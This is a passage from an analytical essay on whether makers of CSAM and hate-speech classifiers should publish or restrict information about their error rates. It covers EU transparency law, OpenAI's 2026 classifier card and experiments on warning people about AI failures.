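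The fix is also likely to be partial. If retraining raised the invented classifier's recall in the weak category from 60% to 80%, the classifier would still miss 20 of the 100 violations there. An operator could lower its threshold in the meantime, but would then flag more permitted content. The investigative outlet Follow the Money gives figures for this trade-off in *EU-backed surveillance software for detecting child abuse has serious flaws, manufacturer admits* (2024), which Muffett reposted on his blog. In tests cited by the European Commission, Thorn's software missed about 20% of the abuse images when set to a precision of 99.9%. In a March 2022 policy paper, Thorn acknowledged a trade-off "in how much illegal material is found".

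The software practice of patching a weakness before publishing it is hard to copy when fixes are only partial, because the weakness may never be completely gone. Someone who favours secrecy would conclude that publication is never entirely safe. But a provider that waits for a complete fix may never tell its operators about the weakness, and they will go on trusting the classifier where they shouldn't.

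The third difference is that every operator that uses the model may have the same weakness. Software bugs are widespread too, but a patch can remove them everywhere at about the same time. An evader who learned of a classifier's gap might benefit on dozens of platforms until the provider produced a better version and each operator installed it. Operators can't easily switch, because there are so few commercial classifiers for novel CSAM. However, the platforms won't be equally exposed, because they choose their own thresholds and may combine the classifier with other signals of the kind Muffett describes. Keeping quiet also leaves the gap open at every customer, when a single warning from the provider would reach them all.

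Even supporters of transparency accept that the comparison with software has limits. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue that AI developers should learn from the security field. But they concede that when an AI system optimises a proxy for its real goal, as many do, disclosing that metric can make it easier to game, and they see no good parallel for this in security. They add that anyone who analyses a system without knowing its metrics will probably understand it badly. Their concession is about the metric a model is trained to optimise, and it applies much less to recall measured afterwards.

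According to the "many eyes" theory, flaws are easier to find and fix when more people can look for them. The theory applies poorly to CSAM classifiers because few people may lawfully test or retrain one. Publishing a weakness in such a classifier therefore brings in fewer new defenders than publishing a software bug does.

### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a framework for weighing these differences, which compares how much a publication helps attackers do harm with how much it helps defenders prevent it. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed the release of GPT-2, an early text generator, when people on both sides of the argument were borrowing ideas from software security.

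How much publication helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other. It depends next on whether they can understand and use the publication, and how much else they would need. Publication most helps attackers who could use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. How much it helps defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists and how hard it is to spread.

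They illustrate the last point with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace every building's whole lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. A classifier's weakness is easier to address than the locks' weakness but harder than a software bug. An operator can't repair it quickly and completely, but can compensate for some of the weakness, with drawbacks.

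Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. One reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. For example, people recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that habit when criminals learn to fake voices. Another reason is that detection systems may be too expensive or intrusive to use, and attackers can use a freely available one to improve their attacks. They also expect large technology companies to be the most likely to make the relevant discoveries on their own, which reduces what defenders gain from publication.

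They were writing about research that could give attackers new abilities, so their conclusion doesn't transfer directly to a document about a defence. The argument about social habits has little to do with a gap in a classifier. The argument about freely available detection systems applies, but more to a model's weights than to its error rates. They also leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as accountability.

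Under this framework, the case for secrecy is weaker for hate speech than for CSAM. Hartmann and colleagues found the weaknesses of five text-moderation services using ordinary customer access, so a determined evader could probably do the same, and secrecy achieves little. A CSAM classifier is much harder to test from outside. Kumari reports that OpenAI supplies its new one only to vetted organisations. Anyone who tested a platform by uploading abuse images would risk being reported to the police. François and colleagues' claim that adversaries discover hidden weaknesses for themselves is therefore weakest for CSAM classifiers, the kind they wrote about. It also takes no special skill to understand a statement that a classifier does badly on some type of image, though anyone who acted on it would still face a good chance of being caught.

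Operators can't lawfully run such tests either, so they have at least as much to gain from being told about the weaknesses. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing forms of disclosure that differ in what the provider reveals, to whom and when. Documenting a CSAM classifier's weaknesses is dangerous mostly because the public might read about them, whereas most of the defensive benefit comes from telling operators. The safety case for withholding weaknesses from the public is therefore much stronger than the case for withholding them from operators, unless the operators are likely to leak them.

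### Commercial reasons for silence

Providers could tell customers in confidence about a classifier's weaknesses. Microsoft already does business under nondisclosure agreements, and Thorn's licence for its CSAM classifier covers the documentation too. A provider that won't give error rates even to a customer bound to secrecy probably has reasons besides the risk of helping people evade the classifier.

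One such reason is fear of criticism, which keeps providers from publishing before their rivals do. Legal liability is another, because a plaintiff could use a written record of a weakness to argue that the provider knew about it and supplied the classifier anyway. A third is trade secrets, and Hall and colleagues note that companies have long used intellectual property to resist transparency in security too. This reason is fairly weak for error rates, because a competitor can learn from them how well a classifier works but not how to build one. The competitor may cite them to customers, but François and colleagues want buyers to be able to make that comparison.

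Officials can cite commercial interests to withhold information about detection technology. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2023), a journalist asked in June 2022 for the Commission's communications with Thorn, which it had consulted while drafting a law on detecting CSAM. The Commission withheld all or part of three papers describing Thorn's technology, along with the minutes of a meeting, saying that disclosure would harm Thorn's commercial interests. It also cited public security for a different document, but not for the papers about the technology.

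In its *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024), the European Ombudsman ruled that the Commission had failed to justify most of its redactions. The Ombudsman's staff read the documents and found that much of the withheld information was general or had already been published by Thorn. An institution that withholds information to protect commercial interests has to explain how disclosure would specifically harm them, and the risk must be foreseeable rather than hypothetical. According to the decision, Follow the Money obtained the documents from the Swedish government instead, but the Commission still refused to release them. The Commission consulted Thorn before making its arguments for withholding the information, so those arguments are only indirect evidence of Thorn's own motives.

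An organization can also give both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy. Europol, the EU's police agency, withheld some of its exchanges with Thorn, citing public security and commercial interests among other grounds, according to the European Ombudsman. Such a list doesn't show which reason would have been enough alone.

What a provider withholds, and from whom, gives better clues to its motive. A provider worried about evaders should be able to explain, at least in general terms, which kind of figure would help them and why. It should also be willing to tell operators more than it tells the public. A provider worried about comparison with its rivals has reason to refuse both the explanation and the extra disclosure, and to publish favourable figures while withholding unfavourable ones that are no more detailed.

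Preventing evasion is a poor reason for hiding a classifier's false positive rate, because someone trying to share abuse images gains little from knowing how often it flags innocent family photographs. A wish to avoid criticism and liability is a much better explanation. One of the papers the Commission withheld was called "False Positive Mitigation". Follow the Money found that it contained little detail, but the paper did make clear that Thorn's software would flag some innocent images and that people would have to review them.

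## The case for telling only some people, and what the law requires

Under restricted disclosure, a provider gives operators, auditors and regulators the details of its classifier's weaknesses and gives the public a summary. With the invented classifier, customers might learn that recall falls to 60% on a particular type of video, while the public would learn that recall is 87% overall and lower for some content.

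This is a fairly standard position in debates about platform regulation. In *Getting Transparency Right*, Keller and Levy (2022) recommended that platforms publish aggregate figures for everyone and give more sensitive data to vetted researchers. They also wanted legal protection for researchers who collect public data from platforms without asking, so that nobody could be the sole gatekeeper. Keller and Levy, who had worked at Google and Twitter, shared some of the concern about helping abusers, and said transparency laws shouldn't force platforms to reveal their tactics against spammers. They were writing about platforms in general, but a classifier provider could divide its information in much the same way.

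### How restricted disclosure works

The simplest form of limited disclosure is a document that customers may read but not pass on. Microsoft and Thorn already have suitable contracts, and a provider with such a contract could add error rates by content type to the documentation its customers receive. This would cost little and reach every customer at once. But customers would have to accept the figures without checking them, and could compare them with a rival's only if both companies had measured the same things. An operator still choosing a product would have to sign a confidentiality agreement with every provider it was considering to see their documents before buying.

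Vetted access lets approved outsiders test the model. According to ROOST, the free classifiers for novel CSAM go only to organisations that can review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. An approved operator can run the classifier on its own traffic to see how many items its reviewers will have to check and how many of those are false alarms. The operator still won't learn much about recall, because it can't lawfully keep the abuse images needed for that test. A developer can restrict a model and still publish its documentation, as OpenAI (2026) did when it published the card for its new classifier, which it supplies only to approved organisations.

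A closed evaluation server would avoid the problem of who may hold the images. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body, such as NCMEC or the UK's Internet Watch Foundation, keep a curated set of verified material on a secure machine. A developer would submit its model, and the trusted body would run it on the images without showing them to the developer, then return scores broken down by content type, demographic group and source. Hospitals and medical researchers use similar arrangements for patient records.

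Every provider would face the same images, so their published scores could be compared. Testing on the server would also show if a provider had tested its classifier only on easy material. However, the trusted body would need a lot of images in each category. If a classifier catches 60 of the 100 images in a category, the margin of error on that 60% is about ten percentage points either way. With 1,000 images, it falls to about three. The body would also have to limit how often developers could submit, since a developer that kept adjusting its model and resubmitting could raise its score without improving the model's performance elsewhere.

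François and colleagues want the scores to go into model cards. Keeping the test images secret doesn't determine who should see the results, so the trusted body could instead send the detailed scores to operators and regulators and publish only a summary.

ROOST has started work on part of this. On 10 November 2026 it announced a study of the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, led by Rebecca Portnoff, its first scientific fellow. The study will assess gaps in what the tools detect and produce a practical guide to evaluating them. Six days later, when OpenAI released its classifier and called for shared, independent benchmarking, ROOST said this need was central to Portnoff's research. How much the study helps operators will depend partly on whether it reports results for named products. If it reports only that tools of some general type do badly on video, an operator would know what to ask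 its provider, but not how its own classifier performs. The guide could be useful either way, particularly to an operator that has never evaluated such a tool.

The last form, delayed publication, comes from software security, where it is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company responsible and sets a date for making it public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days for a fix, and then up to 30 more for users to install it. The company gets time to protect its users, but the deadline stops it from delaying indefinitely.

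A provider could follow the same pattern by telling its operators about a weak category, giving them a few months to add safeguards, and then publishing. This would largely address the concern that publication exposes gaps no other safeguard covers yet. Retraining may never remove the weakness completely, so the deadline would have to depend on how long operators reasonably need to add another safeguard, not on when the provider fixes the model. Someone would also have to enforce the deadline. In software, an outside researcher who finds a flaw can publish it if the company does nothing. With a CSAM classifier, the provider is often the only one who knows about the weakness, so there may be no one else to hold it to a deadline it sets for itself.

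### The REPHRAIN evaluation

The UK government has already paid for something close to an independent public test. Its Safety Tech Challenge Fund supported five prototypes for detecting or blocking CSAM on end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and the receiver can read a message. REPHRAIN, the UK's national research centre on privacy and online harm, evaluated all five at the request of the Department for Culture, Media and Sport. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention and Detection Tools* (Peersman, Tomas Llanos and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. REPHRAIN believes this was the first independent, public evaluation of automated industry tools for protecting children online.

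The team published draft criteria in March 2022, invited comments for two weeks, and released the final version in July. It had nine criteria, covering human rights, security and fairness as well as performance. Many of the questions under these criteria would suit a model card. The evaluators asked how realistic the test data were, what each system's limitations were, and how it performed for victims of different ages, genders and ethnicities. They also asked how each developer weighed responsible disclosure against the chance that offenders would take advantage of the information.

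*Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention & Detection Tools*, a set of slides about the project by Peersman, May-Chahal and colleagues, describes the evaluation as qualitative. The evaluators read project descriptions and regular progress reports, held review sessions with the suppliers, and recorded whether each tool had measures that met the criteria. This method can reveal that a supplier has never checked its tool on some group of children, but not what share of images the tool misses. According to the slides, a key challenge is how to report an evaluation without enabling attacks or compromising commercial interests. A provider writing a model card faces the same dilemma.

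*A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation* (Bentham's Gaze, 2023) is scathing about the government's challenge, arguing that nobody except the sender and receiver can know anything about an encrypted message. It still says the REPHRAIN team did a very decent job "with their hands tied behind their backs". Praise from a critic of the whole programme is some evidence that the evaluation was independent. But the tools were prototypes with five months of funding and few if any customers to lose. Thorn and Google have much more at stake, and an evaluator would probably find it harder to get the same access to their products.

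### Leaks, exclusion and public pressure

One objection to restricted disclosure is that the details will leak, and a leak can't be undone. Dozens of companies use Thorn's CSAM detection products, and at each one, engineers, managers and reviewers might need to know where the classifier does badly. An evader might also apply to become a customer. PhotoDNA leaked despite Microsoft's nondisclosure agreements.

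Supporters can answer that a leak leaves the provider roughly where publication would have, except that operators have had advance warning. This is a good answer only if the operators used the time to prepare. A provider can also limit the damage from a leak by giving people no more than they need. To send more videos to reviewers, an operator needs to know that recall on video is 60%, but doesn't need the model's weights or a collection of failing examples.

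Small operators have the least capacity to test a classifier and may also struggle to pass the vetting. ROOST writes that a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered services report too little or nothing. It believes many of these services want to help but lack the tools. ROOST offers free software called Coop, which provides review queues and a connection to NCMEC, so that a small organisation can meet the conditions for getting a classifier. The organisation still has to find and train people to look at the images. A provider that restricts its documentation could at least apply the same entry conditions to the documents as to the classifier, and let any applicant see them before it commits.

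Outside researchers are harder to accommodate. A company that picks its own auditors can turn away the ones it expects to be critical. Keller and Levy say that some of the most important research on platforms came from people who scraped public data or used open archives without a gatekeeper's permission. Hartmann and colleagues also didn't need permission to audit text-moderation services. If the five companies could have refused them access, the weakness on implicit hate speech might have stayed undocumented.

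This objection is strong for text moderation but much weaker for CSAM. The law already prevents nearly all researchers from testing a CSAM classifier, so giving vetted researchers access through a closed server would allow more people to test one than can now. It is important that somebody other than the provider does the vetting.

Restricted disclosure also removes much of the public pressure that Schneier thinks makes companies improve. Customers bound to secrecy can complain to the provider or leave, but few other providers offer CSAM classifiers. Parents and journalists would see only the summary, and a provider could hide weaknesses by reporting only overall recall.

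A better summary would give the lowest recall in any tested category without naming the category. People would then know that the classifier misses four in ten violations in some category, and could press the provider to do better, while evaders wouldn't learn which category it was. An auditor or closed server would have to confirm the figure, since a provider could raise it by not testing its worst category. Such a summary wouldn't work for differences between groups of children, which would have to be public for accountability.

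Regulators could apply some of the missing pressure if they received detailed, comparable figures. EU law entitles them to a lot of information, and the record of one reporting scheme shows what they have received.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides for both public and restricted disclosure. Article 15 requires online services to report publicly on their content moderation at least once a year. A service that uses automated tools must describe them, state their purposes, and give indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate, along with any safeguards it applies. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

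Article 42 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months and to break down the accuracy indicators by each official language of the member states. This could reveal, for example, that a hate speech classifier works well in German but badly in Maltese. But neither article requires a breakdown by kind of content, so an operator could report the same accuracy for a language whether its classifier missed mostly slurs or mostly insinuation.

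Article 42 also requires very large platforms to publish their risk assessments, the measures they have taken to reduce those risks, and the results of independent audits. They may remove information if they consider that publishing it might reveal confidential information, create significant vulnerabilities in the security of the service, undermine public security or harm users. They must still send the complete version to the European Commission and the national regulator, with reasons for each removal. They can't redact the accuracy indicators. EU lawmakers therefore treated error rates by language as safe to publish, while allowing a platform to withhold an auditor's description of a particular weakness.

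Article 40 requires more disclosure to regulators and vetted researchers. Regulators may ask a very large platform to explain how it designed and tested its algorithms. Vetted researchers can obtain data for studying systemic risks if they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. A platform may object that a request would expose confidential information or create a significant security vulnerability, but it must then propose another way to meet the request.

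All these duties fall on operators. A company that only supplies a classifier to other services doesn't have to publish anything under Article 15, even if dozens of platforms depend on its model. An operator can therefore be legally required to report a classifier's error rate even if the supplier has never disclosed that rate to it.

Article 15 doesn't say how to calculate accuracy or the rate of error, and the moderation figures that large platforms publish can be used in several calculations. Thompson (2026), in *The Corporate Case for Platform Transparency*, gives an example from Meta's own transparency reporting, which is separate from its DSA reports. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta removed 21 million posts for nudity and sexual content and found 97% of them automatically. It later restored 1.88 million posts, 879,000 of them after an appeal, so it reversed about 9% of the removals.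 That percentage is some evidence of how often Meta removes posts wrongly, though some mistakes go unnoticed and some restorations may have other causes. It doesn't measure how many violating posts stayed up.

Platforms can also roughly estimate recall by comparing the amount of content they remove with an estimate of how much rule-breaking content is circulating. Facebook has promoted a measure of the latter called prevalence, for which staff check a sample of all content and extrapolate. Keller and Levy describe the measure as notoriously expensive, particularly across many languages and cultures. It would be harder still to use for CSAM, which is so rare that a random sample would need to be enormous to contain any.

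### The ePrivacy exception for CSAM detection

In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exception to the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications and has covered webmail and messaging apps since December 2020. The exception let these services choose to keep scanning messages for child sexual abuse material and grooming. Those that did had to limit errors as far as possible and report every year on "the numbers and ratios of errors (false positives) of the different technologies used".

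The wording leaves out misses, so a service could comply with this duty in full without ever estimating how much abuse material its classifier let through. Parliament and the member states were restricting people's privacy, so they wanted to know how often the tools would flag innocent messages.

The services didn't fully comply. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers figures that five companies submitted for 2023 and 2024. None of them gave separate error figures for each technology, and they used different calculation methods.

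| Company | Error ratio, 2023 | Error ratio, 2024 | What the company divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Flagged items that reviewers did not confirm, by all flagged items |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored and account actions reversed, by items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account actions reversed, by appeals (0 out of 0) |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action, by all flagged cases |
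| Microsoft | None | None | Said it had too little data |

Google's and Meta's 2024 ratios can't be meaningfully compared, although Meta's looks about four times better, because the companies counted different things. Google counted the flags that its reviewers rejected, 10 out of 1,834. Meta counted the decisions it reversed after users appealed, roughly 1,800 out of 1.5 million, and many people whose content is wrongly removed never appeal. LinkedIn's ratio is 0% because it had no reversals and no appeals to count.

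The figures also cover different technologies. Google's are for hash matching, although it told the Commission that it also uses classifiers to find new material. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported on new CSAM and grooming, so its higher ratio may reflect a harder task rather than a worse tool. Yubo has elsewhere described its grooming detector as 87% accurate, meaning reviewers confirmed 87 of every 100 flagged cases. This measure is usually called precision, and the detector could have scored 87% while missing most of the grooming on the service.

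The Commission adopted a standard reporting form in November 2024, but none of the companies used it for that year's report because, they said, it had arrived too late in the reporting period. The Commission concluded that the companies had failed to comply with their obligation. It also concluded that the data were insufficient to determine definitively whether the exception was proportionate, though it saw no sign that the exception was disproportionate. The first report, in December 2023, had found similar problems.

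The Commission says that false positives are as rare as 1 in 50 billion for some tools, but outsiders may never have checked that figure. CRIN's *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online* gives the same rate for PhotoDNA and adds that no independent review of the technology exists and that some experts question the rate.

The exception lapsed after 3 April 2026. The European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records that Parliament rejected the Commission's proposed two-year extension on 26 March by 311 votes to 228. The member states then revived the plan as a new regulation. In July Parliament accepted it with an amendment excluding end-to-end encrypted messages, and the member states approved the change on 23 July. The new exception applies from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028, according to *The “Chat Control 1.0”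 saga* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group that opposes the scanning.

Parliament came close to voting for a ban on using classifiers to detect novel CSAM. EDRi reports that 345 members supported an amendment to ban scanning for unknown material and 237 opposed it, but the procedure required 360 votes. Support for a ban is therefore widespread in Parliament, and the proposal may return in the negotiations on a permanent law, which were still going on in December.

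The new exception keeps the old duty to report false positives and again has no equivalent duty for misses. Under the text in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), the first reports are due six months after the regulation enters into force, so they should be due around the end of January 2027. Before using a detection technology, a service must also assess its effect on data protection and consult the supervisory authority, which can give written advice. The authority could ask about known weaknesses at that stage without making the answers public. The old exception had similar conditions, and the Commission says the companies submitted no information on whether they had carried out the assessments or consultations.

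### The AI Act and California's AB 587

François and colleagues mention the EU's AI Act as a law that is making this kind of documentation compulsory. Article 13 requires roughly what they want. A provider must give organisations that use its system instructions stating the system's accuracy, the circumstances known to affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people. If Article 13 applied to CSAM classifiers, every organisation using one would be entitled to much of the information in a good model card.

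But Article 13 covers only high-risk systems. The Act defines these through a list of uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, and through a second route for products already subject to safety rules. Content moderation isn't on the list, so an operator that wants its provider's error rates for an ordinary hate speech or CSAM classifier can't rely on Article 13 to get them. There may be exceptions. A classifier that police use to assess evidence might fall under law enforcement, and lawyers could argue about whether a model that estimates age from a face counts as biometric categorisation.

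The best-known attempt in the United States to make platforms report on moderation is California's AB 587. X, formerly Twitter, challenged the law under the First Amendment as compelled speech, and NetChoice also opposed it. Keller and Levy had warned in 2022 that companies might challenge reporting duties on those grounds. A district court refused to suspend the law, but in September 2024 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision for the most contested provisions.

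Those provisions required companies to say whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, to describe their policies on each, and to report how much content they had flagged in each. The court held that this would probably force companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and found that the provisions were likely to fail. California settled with X in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them. The provisions that X had blocked did not include the duty to describe how automated systems enforce a platform's terms and when people review the results.

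The court based its decision on compelled speech and didn't resolve NetChoice's objection that reports like these help abusers. Its reasoning leaves room for a narrower law, such as one requiring companies to report the share of verified abuse images that a classifier catches. That share is a measurement, and reporting it doesn't require a company to take a position on what counts as extremism. A company might still challenge such a law, but it would have a harder time arguing that the figure was an opinion.

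### Whether the published figures reveal a gap

An operator looking for a specific gap would learn almost nothing from the figures these laws have produced so far. The invented classifier flags 10,860 items, of which 9,990 are permitted, so by Google's method its error ratio is 92%. If the classifier caught nothing in its weak category, it would flag 60 fewer violations and the ratio would rise to 92.5%. Someone who saw those two figures in successive annual reports would have little reason to suspect that the classifier had stopped working on an entire kind of content.

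Meta's method, which counts decisions reversed on appeal, would be no more informative. People appeal when they think a platform was wrong to remove something. Nobody appeals because a platform failed to detect abuse images they posted, so even an accurate count of reversals can't reveal misses.

These figures would be equally useless to an evader. Platforms have more or less complied with the present reporting duties without disclosing the kind of weakness at issue in the argument about publication, so these duties are poor evidence for either side.

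The accuracy indicators by language come closest to being useful. If a large platform reported much lower accuracy in Hungarian than in French, a smaller operator with Hungarian users would have a reason to test its own classifier in Hungarian. The smaller operator would still need to run the test, because the large platform's figure is for a system that may use a different model and threshold.

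## Whether operators do better when told where a classifier fails

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI published a model card for its CSAM image classifier that is far more specific than anything the EU's reporting rules have produced. OpenAI breaks the results down by age, race and sex, and covers both photographs and AI-generated images. ROOST notes that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and for some demographic groups, and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. OpenAI also explains why precision on a test set can be very different from precision on live traffic, the same effect that lowered the invented classifier's precision from 99% to 8%.

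Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups OpenAI reported. It missed roughly 39%, against 10% to 16% for the other groups, so an abuse image of a Black child was two and a half to four times as likely to get through. The test images came from NCMEC's past cases, so the size of the gap on a real platform depends on how closely those cases resemble what people upload there.

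Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) also reports results from three companies that tried the classifier early. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as novel CSAM. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

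Of these figures, only SafetyKit's measures recall. The 72% measures precision and, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*, comes from production images that people reviewed. It is therefore a better guide to live traffic than a test-set figure, but it covers only high-confidence flags at one company. An operator whose users mostly post family photographs could see much lower precision. The ban rate is harder to interpret because a company may remove an image without banning anyone.

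OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool. On images that users had uploaded, it estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, and that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. The second estimate follows from the first, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be right. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* describes the 48% as a fall in false flags, but Kumari and Newsroom America give it as a fall in all flags, which is the number an operator needs for planning reviewers' work. These figures don't show how much the classifier misses in its weak categories, so an operator has only the card to judge that by.

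OpenAI restricts access to the classifier, but an operator can study its weaknesses in the public card before applying for access, without signing anything. UA.News reports that John Buckley, OpenAI's head of child safety public policy, said the company won't provide the classifier to individual developers who lack training in reviewing such material.

Rodriguez and colleagues think the card makes children safer. They write that operators can use information like this to set thresholds and decide when to bring in human reviewers, while developers and research funders can see where improvement is most needed. They also warn against reading too much into the racial categories, which are US categories and don't measure physical appearance. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, probably perform differently, so an operator that uses another provider's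 classifier can't tell from the card whether it has the same gap.

Their article appeared eight days after the card, so they could only predict what operators would do with it. They also had reasons to welcome the card, since several of them had called for one in April and François helps run ROOST, which connected the classifier to Coop. Their prediction is plausible for some of the weaknesses OpenAI documented but much less plausible for others.

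### Recognising the weak category in time

An operator can send items from a weak category to reviewers or another tool only if it can identify those items when they arrive, before anyone knows whether they break a rule.

Video passes this test because operators can recognize it by file type. An operator that learns OpenAI's classifier is untested on video can send its videos elsewhere the same day. OpenAI's developer guide lists Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API for novel material in videos, and YouTube's CSAI Match for videos already identified. It is unclear how well Safer and the Content Safety API work on video, since neither provider has published a card.

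An operator can't easily act on the racial gap. To route images of Black children to reviewers, it would have to infer the race of the people in every picture its users upload, nearly all of which are innocent. That would take another model, which would make its own errors, and many users would reasonably object to having their photographs sorted by race. A separate, lower threshold for images of Black children would require the same sorting. The weakness on the youngest children is easier to act on, because age estimation is already common in child-safety tools, but an age estimator that does poorly on the same images as the classifier would miss many of them.

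For some weaknesses in text moderation, operators can't identify the affected comments without solving the original classification problem. For example, all five services in Hartmann and colleagues' audit missed implicit hate speech more often than explicit hate speech, but a tool that could reliably pick out implicit hate speech would already be a better hate speech classifier. A weakness in Hungarian is easy to act on because software can identify the language of most comments.

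Recognizing the weak category imperfectly can still reduce review work, but errors shrink the saving considerably when the category is a small part of the traffic. Suppose an operator has a tool that selects 80% of the invented weak category, along with 10% of everything else. If reviewers checked every unflagged item it selected, they would look at about 113,000 items and find 41 violations, 32 of them in the weak category. They would review about 2,750 items per violation found, compared with about 490 with perfect recognition and about 7,600 with random sampling. Most of the fifteenfold saving from perfect recognition is lost because the tool wrongly selects 10% of the other content, which makes up 98% of the traffic.

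When an operator can't recognise a weak category, its remaining options are to lower the threshold for all content, add a second detector that doesn't share the weakness, or have the provider retrain the model.

Lowering the threshold is crude but may be surprisingly efficient. Suppose it raises the invented classifier's recall from 60% to 75% in the weak category and from 90% to 95% elsewhere, and raises the false positive rate from 1% to 3%. The operator would catch 60 more violations and flag about 20,000 more permitted items, or 333 for each extra violation. With these numbers, lowering the threshold finds more violations per item reviewed than even perfect routing does. However, recall in the weak category would remain 20 points below the rest, and the operator would wrongly flag three times as many permitted items as before. With real numbers, the opposite could easily be true of efficiency,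 so the operator needs to see how precision and recall change with the threshold. Rodriguez and colleagues say OpenAI gives substantial detail on how they change.

An operator may also know that a weakness affects its service as a whole even if it can't spot the problem in any single image. If most of the children in the pictures on a photo-sharing site are Black, 61% may be a better estimate of the classifier's recall there than any overall figure. The site could reasonably set a lower threshold from the start or try a different product, without having to sort anyone's photographs by race. The figures on race are very useful to such an operator, while an operator with a mixed population of users can mainly use them to press OpenAI for a better model.

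### Experiments on telling people about a model's failures

There don't seem to be any controlled studies of operators given a classifier's error rates. The closest evidence comes from laboratory experiments, mostly from 2019 to 2023, in which people made decisions with an AI system's help and some learned where it failed.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, ran the experiment that most resembles giving someone a list of known weaknesses. They recruited 225 people online and assigned each person one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. One group worked alone. A second saw an AI system's answers and was told that it was 90% accurate. The third also saw warnings on certain items, such as a note that the model was only 20% accurate for that type. The researchers had scripted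 the AI's answers so that it was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items each person saw, 40% of the five items in one weak category and 20% of the five in another.

People given the warnings scored significantly higher than people working alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people were about 90% accurate without help. However, the warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy over the AI's answers alone in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but the result is less encouraging than the paper's summary suggests.

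The warning helped most clearly with a pair of similar woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's wrong answers without a warning did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the warning removed this harm. It could help only people who were able to identify the bird without relying on the AI, and most people could tell the two woodpeckers apart.

With fake reviews, the warnings made no significant difference in the weak categories. There were only two possible answers, so if an AI system is right 20% of the time, doing the opposite of what it suggests gives 80% accuracy. The participants had the information they needed to do this but didn't. Cabrera and colleagues suspect they didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

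Cabrera and colleagues also found that people who received warnings about some items tended to rely more on the AI for the others. This was right in their experiment, because the AI was 95% accurate on the items without warnings. But a real model card covers only the weaknesses that the provider has looked for, so an operator that reads about three weak categories may become too confident in the classifier's performance on a fourth that nobody has tested.

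The experiment also differed from moderation because the warnings appeared on screen next to the items they applied to, so participants didn't have to work out which items were in a weak category. Its results are therefore relevant to a weakness on video, where the affected items are easy to recognize, but hardly relevant to a weakness on race, where they are harder to spot.

### Teaching, and weaknesses that are hard to learn

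Other researchers have tried to teach people to recognise the weak categories for themselves. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag gave participants nine examples chosen to show where the AI was stronger or weaker than they were. After working through each one, participants saw the correct answer and two similar examples, then wrote a one-sentence lesson. Only half of the participants described the weak categories accurately, and they performed significantly better than the rest.

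In the next version, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore had a language model write the descriptions instead of the participants. They first recorded where people relied on the AI when they shouldn't have, or ignored it when it was right. An algorithm then grouped similar cases in which these habits did the most damage, and the language model described each group. New participants learned these descriptions through examples before starting work. Some also saw a recommendation on each item about whether to use the AI's answer.

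The researchers tested this on two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred pictures of roads and answering multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows average accuracy.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons and with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
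| Person with AI, recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

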